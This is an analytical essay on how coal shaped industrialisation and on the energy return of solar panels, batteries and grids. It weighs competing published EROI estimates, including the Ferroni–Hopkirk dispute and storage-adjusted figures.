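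Distance from coalfields also mattered less once transport became cheap. Denmark's dairy industry grew rapidly in the nineteenth century on imported coal, which fuelled its steam-driven cream separators. Henriques (2016) reports that when coal imports became difficult during the First World War, creameries turned to local peat and found it expensive and unsatisfactory. A country could evidently industrialise without its own coalfields, but it was hard to replace coal in machines designed for it.

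### Two centuries of growth in Sweden

Stern and Kander (2011), in *The Role of Energy in the Industrial Revolution and Modern Economic Growth*, studied Sweden, which has unusually long records of energy use. Their measure includes food, fodder and firewood as well as modern fuels. The value of this energy fell from about 90 percent of GDP in 1800 to just over 10 percent in 2000.

They fitted a production function like the one in the earlier discussion of substitution, with energy as one input and a combination of capital and labour as the other. They estimated an elasticity of substitution between the two of 0.64 to 0.69, low enough for scarce energy to limit output. In such a model, as energy becomes abundant, its share of income falls and growth depends more on other things.

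Stern and Kander then ran the model with one influence at a time held at its 1800 level.

| Held at its 1800 level | Swedish GDP per head in 2000, compared with the full model |
|---|---|
| Quality of energy, such as the share of electricity | 79% |
| Quantity of energy | 42% |
| Technology that makes labour more productive | 28% |
| Technology that makes energy more productive | 24% |

If the quantity, quality and productivity of energy all stay at their 1800 levels, GDP per head in 2000 is only a third of what it was in 1800, because a much larger population shares the same effective supply. Energy is the main source of growth until about 1950, when technology that makes labour more productive takes over. This would explain how energy could have been vital to industrialisation even though many modern economists leave it out of their growth models.

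However, the largest energy effect in the table comes from technology, which Stern and Kander define to include new products such as steam engines and computers. Mokyr could count most of that effect as useful knowledge. The model also treats population, inventions and the energy supply as independent of one another, though a shortage of fuel would surely have changed all three. Capital data begin only in 1850, and the model fits the record only if labour-related technology got worse in the late nineteenth century, which Stern and Kander find hard to explain. Because of these problems, the change over time is more believable than the exact percentages.

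Energy stopped being Sweden's main constraint on growth because the supply and productivity of energy grew quickly for two centuries. It could become the main constraint again in an automated economy if machines multiplied much faster than the energy supply.

### A store of energy, not a high energy return

The first mechanised cotton mills probably did not need coal, and coal alone was certainly not enough to cause an industrial revolution, since people in England had burned it for centuries before one began. There is a much stronger case that growth could not have continued on the scale of the later nineteenth century without coal. By then Britain was using more energy than its woods and rivers could have supplied, and nobody has shown that imported wood could have made up the difference.

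None of this depended on coal having a higher EROI than wood. Suppose a woodcutter eats 4 kWh of food and cuts 200 kilograms of wood each day. The wood holds about 1,100 kWh of heat, so if his food is the only energy input, the EROI is about 280. But at the yield that Clark and Jacks use, he would cut an acre's annual growth in less than a week. An organic economy could get a high EROI on wood and still run short of energy, because more energy required more land. Coal had accumulated over millions of years, so miners could increase output without waiting for trees to grow.

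Solar panels also escape the limit that Wrigley described, although they depend on sunlight and land as trees do. An acre of managed woodland produces about 7,000 kWh of heat a year. With the sunshine in the IEA PVPS example, an acre one-third covered with panels would produce about 330,000 kWh of electricity a year. Britain is less sunny, but even half that amount would be more than 20 times the heat from the wood. Electricity can also drive a motor directly, without the losses of a steam engine.

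Solar power lacks coal's built-in storage. A tonne of coal holds about 7,750 kWh of heat and can sit in a heap until someone needs it. Coal is also easy to move by ship or wagon, while electricity needs a cable, a battery, or conversion into a fuel.

Solar electricity can replace fossil fuels for some high-temperature work, since electric furnaces already produce raw silicon and melt steel. But many furnaces have to stay hot for days at a time, so running them on solar power requires energy storage. Replacing coke is harder because it both heats a blast furnace and supplies the carbon that removes oxygen from iron ore. An ironworks without coal therefore needs a different chemical process as well as a different source of heat.

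### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The most useful new evidence would show how cheap coal affected invention. When a canal or railway reached an eighteenth- or nineteenth-century town, coal there became cheaper within a few years, while the town's skills and culture changed much more slowly. Historians could match those dates with local records of fuel prices, wages and patents. If inventors in such towns switched from waterwheels to steam engines but the total value of their inventions stayed the same, Mokyr would be right that resources only influence the direction of invention. If the total rose and stayed higher, cheap energy must also have made invention more valuable overall, and the estimate by Clark and Jacks would be too low.

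Better income data for whole regions, including the places that migrants left, could show whether coal made Europe richer or only moved its workers, which city populations can't show. Long energy accounts like Sweden's for countries with skilled workers but little coal of their own, such as the Netherlands, would also show whether expensive fuel slowed their growth or mainly changed what they produced.

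## How much energy do solar panels return?

Published EROI figures for solar panels range from 0.8 to about 60. A figure of 0.8 would mean that a panel never returns as much energy as was used to produce it. Part of the range reflects physical differences between panels and where they are installed. A panel in a desert produces nearly twice as much electricity as the same panel in Germany, and a panel made today needs far less silicon per watt than one made twenty years ago. The rest comes from differences in how studies count energy. Converting a panel's electricity into the amount of fuel it replaces can more than triple the figure, and counting wages and interest as energy inputs can reduce it from 9 to about 2.

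A rooftop system built now probably delivers about 8 units of electricity for each unit of primary energy invested if the site is cloudy, and about 15 if it is sunny.

### A current system in sun and under cloud

The 2026 IEA PVPS inventory lists the inputs to each manufacturing step separately. Together, the wafer and cell steps use about 60 kWh of electricity per square metre of finished cells, allowing for the 8 to 10 percent of extra wafer that factories use, according to Stucki. Generating that electricity takes about 200 kWh of primary energy at a grid efficiency of 0.3.

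The glass, frame, mounts, cables, inverter and transport add much more. *Energy Return on Energy Invested (ERoEI) for photovoltaic solar systems* (Raugei, Sgouridis and colleagues, 2017) quotes a 2016 estimate of 2,700 MJ, or 750 kWh, of primary energy per square metre for a complete rooftop system. This is probably a little high for a system built today, because panels then used two or three times as much silicon per watt. The margin should help to cover a second inverter, since Stucki assumes panels last 30 years and inverters 15.

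The electricity a panel delivers in its first year is the sunlight it receives multiplied by its efficiency and its performance ratio. The performance ratio is the share of rated output left after losses from heat, dirt, cables and the inverter, and is typically 0.8. Philipps and Warmuth report that commercial silicon panels now reach just under 25 percent efficiency, so 23 percent is a fair assumption for an ordinary one. At a site with 1,250 kWh of sunlight per square metre a year, each square metre of panel then yields 230 kWh. This is equivalent to 1,000 kWh per kilowatt of rated power, the figure Stucki uses for Central Europe. The sunniest places that Murphy and colleagues consider, such as Chile, get 2,300 kWh of sunlight per square metre, which yields 423 kWh.

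Panels also age. If output falls each year by 0.7 percent of its original level, it averages 89.5 percent of that level over 30 years. The EROI at the sunny site is then

(2,300 × 0.23 × 0.8 × 0.895 × 30)/750 ≈ 15.

| | Sunny site | Cloudy site |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity in the first year (kWh per m²) | 423 | 230 |
| Electricity over 30 years (kWh per m²) | 11,400 | 6,200 |
| EROI, plain electricity | 15 | 8 |
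| EROI, primary-energy equivalent, grid efficiency 0.3 | 51 | 27 |
| EROI, primary-energy equivalent, grid efficiency 0.7 | 22 | 12 |
| Payback, plain electricity (years) | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Payback, grid efficiency 0.3 (years) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Payback, grid efficiency 0.7 (years) | 1.2 | 2.3 |

The same panel design can have an EROI of 8 or 51, depending on where it stands and how the analyst counts its electricity. The panel generates as much electricity as went into its silicon cells, 60 kWh, in about seven weeks at the sunny site and three months at the cloudy one.

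This calculation makes two generous assumptions. It uses the 30-year life that the IEA's guidelines recommend, but Philipps and Warmuth use about 20 years, which would lower the plain-electricity figures from 15 and 8 to about 10 and 6. It also assumes rooftop mounts, which are lighter than the ones solar farms need. The 2016 estimate for a system on the ground is 3,800 MJ per square metre, which lowers the 30-year figures to about 11 and 6. These figures are more relevant to an automated economy, which would presumably build mostly on the ground.

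Philipps and Warmuth report a payback of about one year in July 2026, which agrees with the cloudy site at a grid efficiency of 0.3. An earlier edition of their report, from the German research institute Fraunhofer ISE, broke the figure down by country. For a Chinese-made panel of 19.9 percent efficiency, it ranged from 0.44 years in India to 1.42 years in Canada, according to pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021). This threefold gap probably reflects differences in the countries' grids as well as in sunlight. pv Europe's *Fraunhofer ISE PV report facts about solar energy worldwide* explains that the institute converts a panel's electricity into the primary energy that the grid would have used. Canada's grid runs largely on hydropower, so it probably needs less primary energy per unit of electricity, and the same panel output is credited with saving less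 energy there.

*Environmental life cycle assessment of electricity from PV systems* (Frischknecht, 2022) gives an energy payback time of 1.2 years for solar panels on a European roof, but counts only non-renewable energy. This measure is useful for estimating how much fossil fuel a panel saves, but it would mislead anyone planning a solar economy. If solar power ran the factories that make panels, the non-renewable payback time would approach zero, even though the panels would take just as much energy to make.

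### The claim that panels are an energy sink

The lowest well-known estimate is from *Energy Return on Energy Invested (ERoEI) for photovoltaic solar systems* (2016), by two Swiss engineers, Ferroni and Hopkirk. They calculated that a photovoltaic system in Switzerland or Germany returns only about 0.8 units of energy for each unit invested, which would make it an energy sink. *Negative energy return of solar PV in Northern Europe*, on energyskeptic, reproduces most of the paper, including its calculations.

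They began with Swiss statistics, which gave an average output of 106 kWh per square metre a year over the previous ten years. They subtracted 5 percent for time out of service and 1 percent a year for ageing, which left an average of 88.1 kWh a year, or 2,203 kWh over 25 years. They expressed all the energy invested as electricity too, counting each unit of fuel energy as 0.38 units of electricity because modern power stations convert about that share of fuel energy into electricity.

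Building the system took 1,300 kWh per square metre, a figure based on seven earlier studies, and replacing faulty panels and inverters took another 90.

**Fitting solar power into the grid** took 349 kWh. This figure is based on the assumption that a quarter of the output would pass through pumped storage, in which surplus electricity pumps water uphill to drive turbines later. The losses came to 149 kWh, and building the storage took 100 kWh. Backup gas turbines, extra copper and a smarter grid accounted for the remaining 100 kWh.

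**Labour** took 505 kWh per square metre of panel. They estimated that people would be paid 1,175 francs per square metre to manage the project, install the system, run it for 25 years and dismantle it. They multiplied this by 0.43 kWh per franc, their estimate of the energy used to produce an average franc of Swiss GDP, including the energy used abroad to make Swiss imports.

**Capital** accounted for 420 kWh, including 54 kWh for taxes. The system cost 1,100 francs per square metre, and they converted 25 years of interest on that sum, at 5 percent, into energy using the same rate of energy per franc.

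These items add up to 2,664 kWh, compared with 2,203 kWh delivered. Ferroni and Hopkirk put the margin of error at 15 percent, so even their upper limit for the energy return is below 1. They consider some of their choices optimistic, such as leaving out the energy used to build the silicon plants and assuming a 25-year life when they suspected it was nearer 17.

They reject the IEA's guidelines, which leave out labour, finance and storage, and convert electricity to its primary-energy equivalent. They think the guidelines work for comparing kinds of panel, but not for deciding whether solar power can sustain a society. They also want analysts to use output measured in the field instead of ideal values. This request is reasonable, and their critics also used measured output.

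### The reply, item by item

Raugei and colleagues redid the calculation for Switzerland. The energy figures below are in kWh of electricity per square metre.

| | Ferroni and Hopkirk | Raugei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Output per year when new | 106 | 120 |
| Output over 25 years | 2,203 | 2,827 |
| Building the system | 1,300 | 290 |
| Faulty equipment | 90 | 3–20 |
| Storage and grid | 349 | left out |
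| Labour and capital | 925 | 54–100 |
| EROI without storage, labour or capital | 1.6 | 9.1–9.7 |
| EROI with all the items each side counts | 0.8 | 6.9–8.1 |

A ten-year average understates what a new panel produces, because the average efficiency of Swiss systems rose from 12 to 16 percent over that decade. Raugei and colleagues fitted a trend to the yearly figures and got 120 kWh per square metre a year. The trend is rough, since they had to infer panel area from rated power, but output had reached 128 kWh per square metre by 2015. They also point out that measured output already reflects breakdowns and some ageing, so subtracting both again counts them twice. For future ageing, they assumed that output falls by 0.5 percent a year.

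The largest correction is to **embodied energy**. Most of the studies behind the figure of 1,300 kWh were 6 to 18 years old, and the two recent ones were a master's thesis and a slide presentation by Ferroni himself. One study assumed wafers 0.35 millimetres thick, with another 0.3 millimetres lost in each cut. Updating the silicon use alone would remove 416 kWh. Raugei and colleagues took the newer estimate of 2,700 MJ for roof systems and 3,800 MJ for ground systems, weighted it towards roofs, and converted it to electricity at 38 percent to get 290 kWh. Two other studies from 2016 gave 323 and 338 kWh.

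Ferroni and Hopkirk's figure of 1,300 kWh is also more than twice the median in their own source, a review by Dale and Benson of 28 reports whose estimates ranged from 300 to 2,000 kWh. Using that median of 585 kWh and changing nothing else would raise the EROI to 1.1. The panel would then return slightly more energy than it took, even with storage, wages and interest included.

**Faulty equipment.** Raugei and colleagues kept the same proportion of the embodied energy, which gives 20 kWh. They consider 3 kWh possible because the share of installations that failed quality tests fell by 86 percent between 2002 and 2013.

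**Storage.** They left out storage because grid-connected solar plants in Switzerland had not needed any new storage. They also consider the 25 percent assumption unsupported. Leaving out storage is fair for one more panel on today's grid, but not for an economy that runs mainly on solar power.

**Labour and capital.** Ferroni and Hopkirk assumed, from their own experience, that a system cost 6,000 francs per kilowatt. The average Swiss home system cost 2,800 francs per kilowatt, and a small German system about 1,400. Raugei and colleagues found that services such as installation, contracting and insurance cost 800 to 1,500 francs per kilowatt. Raugei and colleagues used almost the same figure for energy per franc as Ferroni and Hopkirk, so their energy estimate was lower mainly because their cost figure was lower.

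The service costs in the reply may be too low, because they are mostly ones that owners pay at the start, while nearly half of Ferroni and Hopkirk's labour cost was for running and dismantling the system. Ferroni and Hopkirk assumed that upkeep costs 1.67 percent of the purchase price each year. At a price of 2,800 francs per kilowatt, that upkeep would add about 80 kWh per square metre to the energy invested, and the wider EROI would be about 6 instead of 7 or 8.

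Ferroni and Hopkirk inferred that panels last 17 years because, by the end of 2015, German recyclers had handled 7,637 tonnes of them, about as much as Germany had installed by 1998. But that tonnage included newer panels broken in transport or during installation, and once Germany was installing panels in large numbers, there would be enough of these to distort the comparison. Raugei and colleagues add that subsidies had encouraged some owners to replace early panels that still worked. Both sides used 25 years in their calculations, so this disagreement doesn't affect their results.

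Ferroni, Guekos and Hopkirk (2017) defended their earlier paper's conclusion that panels in such regions are net energy sinks, and argued that the reply to it also had weak points. Upkeep and storage are open to debate, but a return below 1 requires an embodied energy far above what studies of panels from the 2010s found, and the inventories for current panels make such a return even less plausible.

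The disputes over the panel itself and over labour and capital matter about equally. If we accept all the corrections to the panel but keep Ferroni and Hopkirk's 925 kWh for labour and capital, the EROI is 2.3 without storage and 1.8 with the storage they assume. A modern panel would then be an energy source, but a poor one. The case for a high return therefore also depends on how analysts treat wages and interest.

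### Solar plants in Spain

*Spain's Photovoltaic Revolution* (2013), a book by Pedro Prieto and Charles Hall, is harder to dismiss because Prieto had built several large solar plants and managed their finances. Drawing on this experience, he and Hall listed more than 20 activities that the projects had required besides making the panels, including building access roads and power lines and installing fences and security systems. Ferroni and Hopkirk give Prieto and Hall's result as an EROI of 2.45 for Spain, one of the sunniest countries in Europe.

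Most of those items are real uses of energy. Building a road takes fuel and asphalt, and a solar farm can't be built without one. Analysts who follow the IEA's guidelines count mounts, cables and inverters, but may miss some of this surrounding work. The Spanish study is therefore a useful warning that counting only the panel parts leaves out some of the energy used.

It isn't clear how much of the result comes from labour and finance. Ferroni and Hopkirk say the 2.45 includes both, while energyskeptic's preface to their paper gives an EROI of 2.6 and says Prieto and Hall deliberately left labour out. The figure also describes panels from before 2013, which were much less efficient. Panels covering the same area now produce perhaps 50% more electricity, so the roads and fences around them take less energy per unit of output, even if they are built the same way.

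Ferroni and Hopkirk used the Spanish result to support their own. Spanish plants run for about 1.9 times as many productive hours as Swiss ones, so an energy return of 2.45 in Spain corresponds to about 1.3 in Switzerland. The Swiss figure is well below what a modern society would need, but still above 1.

### Comparing solar with other energy sources

Much of the disagreement between studies disappears when analysts apply the same rules to all of them. Murphy and colleagues started with 113 papers, nearly all from 2017 to 2020, and removed duplicates and papers without original or transparent figures. The article gives the number remaining as 31 in one place and 37 in another. The resulting comparison is more consistent than a list of published values, but only four of the remaining papers covered solar panels.

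They followed each fuel to the point of use. Real fuels lose at least as much on the way as the invented ones in their example. The EROI of shale gas falls from 83 at the well to 5.2 after processing and delivery. The median for oil products is 4.2, and hard coal reaches 8.8. Refining and transporting petrol takes energy equal to 11.5 percent of what the petrol contains, so its EROI could not exceed 8.7 even if extracting crude oil took no energy. Local wood chips, at 32, are the main exception.

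Solar, wind and hydropower all have EROIs of about 10 or more in primary-energy equivalent. The article's results section links this statement to a grid efficiency of 0.3, but its conclusion links it to 0.7. An EROI of 10 corresponds to 3 units of electricity per unit of energy invested in the first case and 7 in the second. The higher return seems right for current panels, since even the cloudy rooftop system above reaches an EROI of 12 at a grid efficiency of 0.7.

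Comparing solar's converted EROI with petrol's unconverted one is fair for cars but too generous to solar for many furnaces. For those furnaces, solar's unconverted EROI is a better guide, at 8 to 15 for a rooftop system or 6 to 11 for one on the ground. Before any allowance for storage, these figures are still similar to or higher than those for most fossil fuels at the point of use.

The closest comparison for solar power is fossil-fuelled electricity. Murphy and colleagues estimate an energy return of 10 to 12 for coal and gas power, using a grid efficiency of 0.3, compared with 27 to 51 for the current rooftop system on the same basis. Their fossil figures omit the energy used to build the power stations, which is small compared with the fuel the stations use over their lifetimes.

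### Why older studies understate current panels

Silicon use shows how quickly the data go out of date. The study with wafers 0.35 millimetres thick implied about 16 grams of silicon per watt. Raugei and colleagues report that the industry average had been below 6 grams since 2013. The 2026 inventory implies about 0.47 kilograms of purified silicon per square metre of cells, or about 2 grams per watt at 23 percent efficiency. Efficiency has risen from about 17 percent to almost 25 percent in ten years, so each square metre of glass and aluminium now supports much more output.

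Researchers have measured the combined effect as a learning rate for embodied energy. A study cited by Raugei and colleagues found that embodied energy per watt fell by about 12 percent each time installed capacity doubled. A later review, *Life-Cycle Assessment of Innovative Industrial Processes for Photovoltaic Production* (2025), reports declines of 15 to 25 percent in energy and material use for each doubling of production.

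At the 27 percent annual growth that Philipps and Warmuth report, the solar market doubles about every three years. Resilience's *EROEI estimates show PV to be a fully mature technology* summarises Rembrandt Koppelaar's comparison of 29 studies, which found that their data were on average seven years old. Even at the slower learning rate of 12 percent, seven-year-old data would overstate the energy needed per watt by about a third. A calculated EROI of 10 would then be about 13 for panels made in the year of publication.

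The standard life cycle inventories also rely on old data. The previous IEA PVPS edition, published in 2020, described silicon panels as they were in 2018, and some of its manufacturing figures dated from 2011. In *What's the EROI of Solar?*, Naam traces part of the gap between two widely quoted estimates to silicon data from 2005. Most of the silicon data in the 2026 IEA PVPS edition are from 2022 to 2025. Manufacturers now recycle more silicon within their own plants, according to pv magazine's *IEA PVPS updates benchmark PV life cycle inventory with 83 factory assessments* (2026).

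The new data are most complete for silicon purification, the step that uses the most energy. They cover factories with about 29 percent of the world's capacity for purified silicon, but only 7 percent for cells and 9 percent for panels. The French tenders' preference for low carbon emissions may have little effect on these data, since a silicon plant that runs on hydropower emits little carbon even if it wastes electricity.

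Future gains will probably be harder to achieve. In the rooftop example, silicon and cell processing account for only about a quarter of the embodied energy, so eliminating that energy entirely would raise the EROI by roughly a third. Further large improvements would have to come from lighter frames and mounts, glass that takes less energy to make, higher efficiency or longer life.

### Should wages count as an energy cost?

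Ferroni and Hopkirk count wages because solar power needs a lot of workers, and they estimate that it requires more than seven times as many jobs as nuclear power to supply the same electricity. Workers need food, housing and transport, and nobody would install the panels without being paid. They argue that an energy source must support the people who run it before it can support anyone else. Raugei and colleagues object that the solar figures come mainly from home rooftops, which need more labour than large solar farms.

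Koppelaar leaves wages out because he regards them as a share of society's surplus energy, not an input to the panel. Suppose an installer spends her pay on heating her flat and flying to Spain. If she worked in a bakery instead, she would still heat the flat and probably take the flight, so building fewer panels would not save that energy. The diesel in her van should count because she burns it only to reach the roof, but a careful study of installation would already include it.

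Counting wages can also subtract the same energy twice. If an analyst deducts the energy for the installer's home from the panel's output, and then asks whether the remainder is enough for a society that includes her home, the answer will be too pessimistic. Ferroni and Hopkirk do something close to this when they compare their figure with a minimum EROI of 5 for a sustainable society.

The case for counting interest as an energy input is weaker than the case for counting wages. Paying interest moves money from a panel's owner to a lender and uses almost no energy until the lender spends it. Converting a system's purchase price into energy would also count the energy used to make its parts twice. Estimating all the energy inputs from money would avoid this overlap. Ferroni and Hopkirk's figures for purchase, upkeep, dismantling, interest and taxes total about 2,670 francs per square metre.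 At 0.43 kWh per franc, that is roughly 1,150 kWh, which gives an EROI of 1.9 before storage, more than twice their published result. This estimate is too favourable in one respect, since making panels takes more energy per franc than the average Swiss activity, but it also uses a system price that was far too high, which lowers the EROI.

An EROI that measures how much surplus energy a panel provides should therefore exclude wages. Wages are still part of the panel's cost, because people who install panels can't do something else at the same time.

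Full automation would replace the wage with energy inputs that count under the IEA's rules, namely the robot's electricity, its computing and the energy embodied in its parts. These could still be much smaller than the figure for human labour. Ferroni and Hopkirk's installation cost of 506 francs per square metre represents about 218 kWh at their conversion rate. If an installer costs 100 francs an hour, 506 francs pays for about five hours of work. A robot that took the same time and drew 1 kilowatt, including its computing, would use 5 kWh. The robot would embody about 13,000 kWh at Binder's projected price of $30,000, assuming roughly the same energy per dollar as per franc. Spread over 40,000 hours of work, this adds less than 2 kWh to the job.

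The robot would then use about 7 kWh, compared with the 218 kWh Ferroni and Hopkirk counted. Even if it needed ten times the power and ten times the embodied energy, the total would be about 65 kWh. The people it replaced would still heat their homes, but that energy would come from the panels' surplus, so there would be no reason to count it as an input to the panels.

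## What storage, grids and electrification do to the energy return

A ground-mounted solar farm with an EROI of 6 to 11 delivers most of its electricity in the middle of the day, but an automated economy would also need power at night, during cloudy weeks and far from the panels. Batteries take energy to build and lose some of the electricity that passes through them. Power lines lose some too, and a system with enough panels for winter produces more electricity in summer than anyone can use. Together, these effects reduce the EROI at a sunny site from 11 to between 4 and 6. But an electric motor does far more work per unit of energy than a combustion engine, so a solar system with an EROI of about 5 can replace a fossil-fuel system with an EROI of 8 or 9.

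### From a solar farm to round-the-clock power

Curtailment means throwing away electricity that nobody can use or store at the time, usually by turning panels off. A battery's counterpart to EROI is its energy stored on energy invested, or ESOI, which is the electricity it returns over its life divided by the energy used to build it. Aramendia, Brockway and colleagues (2024), in *Estimation of useful-stage energy returns on investment for fossil fuels*, combine these effects in one formula. If a system stores a share φ of its output, curtails a share ν, and gets back a share η of what it stores, then

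system EROI = (1 − φ − ν + ηφ)/(1/EROI + ηφ/ESOI).

The top line is the electricity that users receive, and the bottom line is the energy invested in panels and batteries, both per unit of electricity generated.

Suppose a sunny solar farm with an EROI of 11 supplies factories that use constant power day and night. For every 100 units of electricity the farm generates, its owners have invested 9.1 units of energy. They send 30 units straight to the factories, put 60 into lithium-ion batteries and curtail 10. Aramendia and colleagues use a round-trip efficiency of 83 percent and an ESOI of 11 for batteries. At that efficiency, the batteries return 50 units, so the factories receive 80 in all. The panels supply them directly for about nine hours a day and the batteries for the other 15. Losses and curtailment alone reduce the EROI to 80/9.1, or 8.8. Building the batteries takes another 50/11,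 or 4.5 units, which reduces the EROI to 80/13.6, or 5.9.

The grid lowers the energy return further. According to *Standard, Point of Use, and Extended Energy Return on Energy Invested (EROI)* (de Castro and Capellán-Pérez, 2020), the world lost 9.2 percent of its electricity between power stations and consumers in 2015, and maintaining existing grids adds about 30 percent to the embodied energy of a solar plant. Including both lowers the EROI in the example to 4.4. The energy sector then uses 23 percent of what it delivers, compared with 9 percent at an EROI of 11. Coal and nuclear plants also need a grid, so this reduction isn't specific to solar power.

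Few people propose running a country on solar panels and batteries alone. Aramendia and colleagues calculated how much electricity would need to be stored or curtailed in published plans for 2050 that rely heavily on wind and solar. The table applies the formula to the same solar farm under three of these plans. It leaves out the energy invested in the grid and assumes that batteries are the only storage.

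| System | Stored | Curtailed | EROI if ESOI is 11 | EROI if ESOI is 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, M23 plan | 6.7% | 1.1% | 10.2 | 10.5 |
| UK, Leading the Way | 30% | 0.1% | 8.3 | 9.3 |
| US, high demand | 24.8% | 14.2% | 7.4 | 8.1 |
| Solar and batteries only | 60% | 10% | 5.9 | 7.0 |

### How much energy a battery gives back

The formula extends one from Barnhart, Dale and colleagues (2013), in *The energetic implications of curtailing versus storing solar- and wind-generated electricity*, who used battery data that Barnhart and Benson had compiled earlier. They calculate ESOI as

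ESOI = ληD/ε,

where λ is the number of times the battery can charge and discharge, D is the share of its capacity used each time, and ε is the energy needed to build one unit of capacity. They found an ESOI of 32 for lithium-ion batteries, 5 for lead-acid batteries and 704 for pumped hydro. A pumped-hydro plant lasts for many decades, but suitable sites are limited.

The ESOI of 32 and the solar farm's EROI of 11 count invested energy differently. Barnhart and colleagues counted each unit of primary energy invested as 0.3 units of electricity, while the solar farm's EROI is electricity per unit of primary energy. Measured the same way as the EROI, their ESOI is about 10.

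They also derived a rule for when storage is worth its energy. Storing surplus electricity gives a better return than discarding it if ESOI/EROI is greater than 1 − φ, where φ is the surplus share of output. Onshore wind had an average EROI of 86 in their data, so with a lithium-ion ESOI of 32 the ratio is 0.37. Discarding surplus wind power therefore gives the better return unless the surplus exceeds 63 percent of output. For the solar farm in the example, the ratio is 1, so storing any surplus gives a better return than discarding it.

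How often a battery is used affects its energy return as much as how it is built. Suppose each kilowatt-hour of capacity takes 450 kWh of primary energy to build and returns 0.66 kWh per cycle. If the battery is used every day for 20 years to store power overnight, its ESOI is almost 11. If it is used only 20 times a year over the same period, to cover long dull spells in winter, its ESOI is 0.6 and it never returns the energy used to build it.

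Aramendia and colleagues also tested much lower ESOI values, from 1.1 to 2.3. An ESOI of 2 would reduce the EROI of the solar-and-battery system to 2.3. But with the construction energy assumed above, a battery in daily use would have to wear out within two to four years to have an ESOI in this range, and grid batteries last much longer.

Batteries have improved since 2013. Barnhart and colleagues warned that data on battery manufacture were often missing or decades old, and the lithium-ion cell they described was about a third cobalt by weight. Most new grid batteries use iron phosphate, which contains no cobalt and usually lasts for more cycles. If a battery took a third less energy to build and lasted a third longer, its ESOI would double, as in the last column of the table. That is a plausible guess for a new battery, but system studies still use the older values.

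### Ten days of storage in Germany

Weißbach, Ruprecht and colleagues published a much-quoted pessimistic estimate in *Energy intensities, EROIs, and energy payback times of electricity generating power plants* (2013). They calculated an EROI of 4.0 for rooftop solar in southern Germany. To make its output as dependable as a coal plant's, they assumed twice as many panels, to allow for winter, and enough pumped hydro to store ten days of average output. This "buffering" lowers the EROI to 2.3 in the preprint and, according to Naam, to 1.6 in the published version.

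The preprint's EROI of 2.3 doesn't follow from its own assumptions. One square metre of panel delivers 8,353 MJ over 25 years and takes 2,102 MJ to build and install. Doubling the panels without delivering more useful electricity halves the EROI to 2.0 before any storage is added. By the preprint's formula, ten days of storage adds about 1,320 MJ, which lowers the EROI to 8,353/5,524, or 1.5, close to the published figure of 1.6.

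In *Rebuttal*, Raugei, Carbajales-Dale and colleagues (2015) objected that the storage estimate is a theoretical maximum, because wind and solar partly fill each other's gaps and some customers can change when they use power. Raugei and colleagues also pointed out that Weißbach and colleagues hadn't required gas or nuclear plants to supply a whole country alone. This reply is good for a mixed grid but less persuasive for an economy that depends mainly on solar power, where something close to the German test is appropriate.

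The panels in that test were also poor by present standards, with an efficiency of 13.2 percent. Replacing them with the current rooftop system at the cloudy site, with the same assumptions about storage and doubling, raises the EROI from 1.5 to 2.5. The EROI of a current system therefore stays well above 1 even with very demanding storage requirements, but Germany would be a bad place to build a solar-only economy.

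### Wider boundaries without any batteries

De Castro and Capellán-Pérez reached an even lower figure for solar than the one above for the current system, though they left out batteries. They put solar's world-average EROI at 7.8 at the power plant, 3.5 at the consumer's socket, and 1.8 once they included indirect energy, such as the energy used to make the machines that make the panels. The paper also gives this last figure as 1.6 and 1.7. On the widest boundary, their results range from 0.6 in Finland to 2.8 in Cyprus. They estimate 3.9 for electricity from fossil fuels.

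Grid maintenance and transmission losses reduce the energy return only from 7.8 to about 5.4. Most of the remaining fall to 3.5 comes from a change in accounting. At the plant, a unit of primary energy invested counts as 0.47 units, the average efficiency of power stations. At the socket, it counts as 0.69 units, the average for all fuels and electricity together. This change increases the energy counted as invested in the same panels by almost half.

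The step from 3.5 to 1.8 rests on the assumption that indirect energy equals direct energy. The supporting evidence comes from studies of car parts, Chinese buildings and British wind farms, and from solar studies in which economy-wide spending data gave 1.6 to 3.1 times as much energy as a tally of factory processes. But Aramendia and colleagues cite work by Gamarra and colleagues in which combining the two methods added only 13 to 33 percent. With that addition, the widest EROI would be 2.6 to 3.1. The indirect energy behind the 1.8 figure also includes labour, which shouldn't count if the aim is to measure surplus energy.

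Newer panels improve the result further. De Castro and Capellán-Pérez assumed a 25-year life, wafers 0.2 millimetres thick, and average output equal to 14.2 percent of rated power, or 1,244 kWh a year per kilowatt. The current inventory gives 1,300 kWh and wafers of 0.13 millimetres. Their EROI of 1.8 rises to 2.9 with that output, a 30-year life, and embodied energy 23 percent lower after two doublings of capacity at the slower learning rate. With the smaller allowance for indirect energy as well, it becomes 4 to 5. These estimates are slightly high, because better panels don't reduce the energy needed to maintain a grid, but 1.8 is still hard to defend as a figure for solar power built now.

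### Why a fast transition looks worse than a finished one

In *Dynamic Energy Return on Energy Investment (EROI) and material requirements* (2019), Capellán-Pérez, de Castro and Miguel González simulated a worldwide switch to almost entirely renewable electricity by 2060. In the model, the EROI of the whole energy system, including fuels, falls from about 12 in 2015 to about 3 around 2055, then recovers to about 5. At the low point, the world has to produce 35 percent more energy to leave society with the same amount. If renewables reach only half of electricity by 2060, the EROI stays near 10.

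Storage accounts for less than 15 percent of the energy invested in these scenarios, but they also include spare power plants to cover periods of low output. When Capellán-Pérez and colleagues treated wind and solar as available on demand, the lowest EROI was 6 instead of 3. The fall in EROI therefore comes mainly from the need for spare capacity and the rush to build everything within a few decades.

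Fast construction lowers the yearly energy return, which is the energy delivered in a year divided by the energy invested in that year. A panel needs all its energy investment at the start but delivers energy for decades. Suppose panels take two years to produce the energy used to make them and last 25 years, which gives a lifetime EROI of 12.5. If the number of panels grows by a quarter each year, building the new ones takes half of the existing ones' output, and the yearly return is only 2. When growth stops, owners replace only 4 percent of the panels each year, and the yearly return rises to 12.5, although each panel's lifetime return has not changed.

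A yearly ratio of 3 is therefore not evidence that a finished solar power system would have an EROI of 3. The burden is still real, because people in 2055 couldn't use the energy that had gone into new power plants. If people wanted the economy to grow as fast as possible, they would choose a low yearly ratio, because most of the energy would go into expansion.

This objection doesn't apply to Weißbach and colleagues, Barnhart and colleagues, or de Castro and Capellán-Pérez, who all used lifetime returns. Aramendia and colleagues used yearly flows for fossil fuels and lifetime returns for solar and wind. This mismatch distorts the comparison only a little, because the fossil industry changes slowly and uses most of its energy in day-to-day operation. Aramendia and colleagues also left out the energy used to build oil rigs and refineries, which somewhat overstates the energy return of fossil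 fuels.

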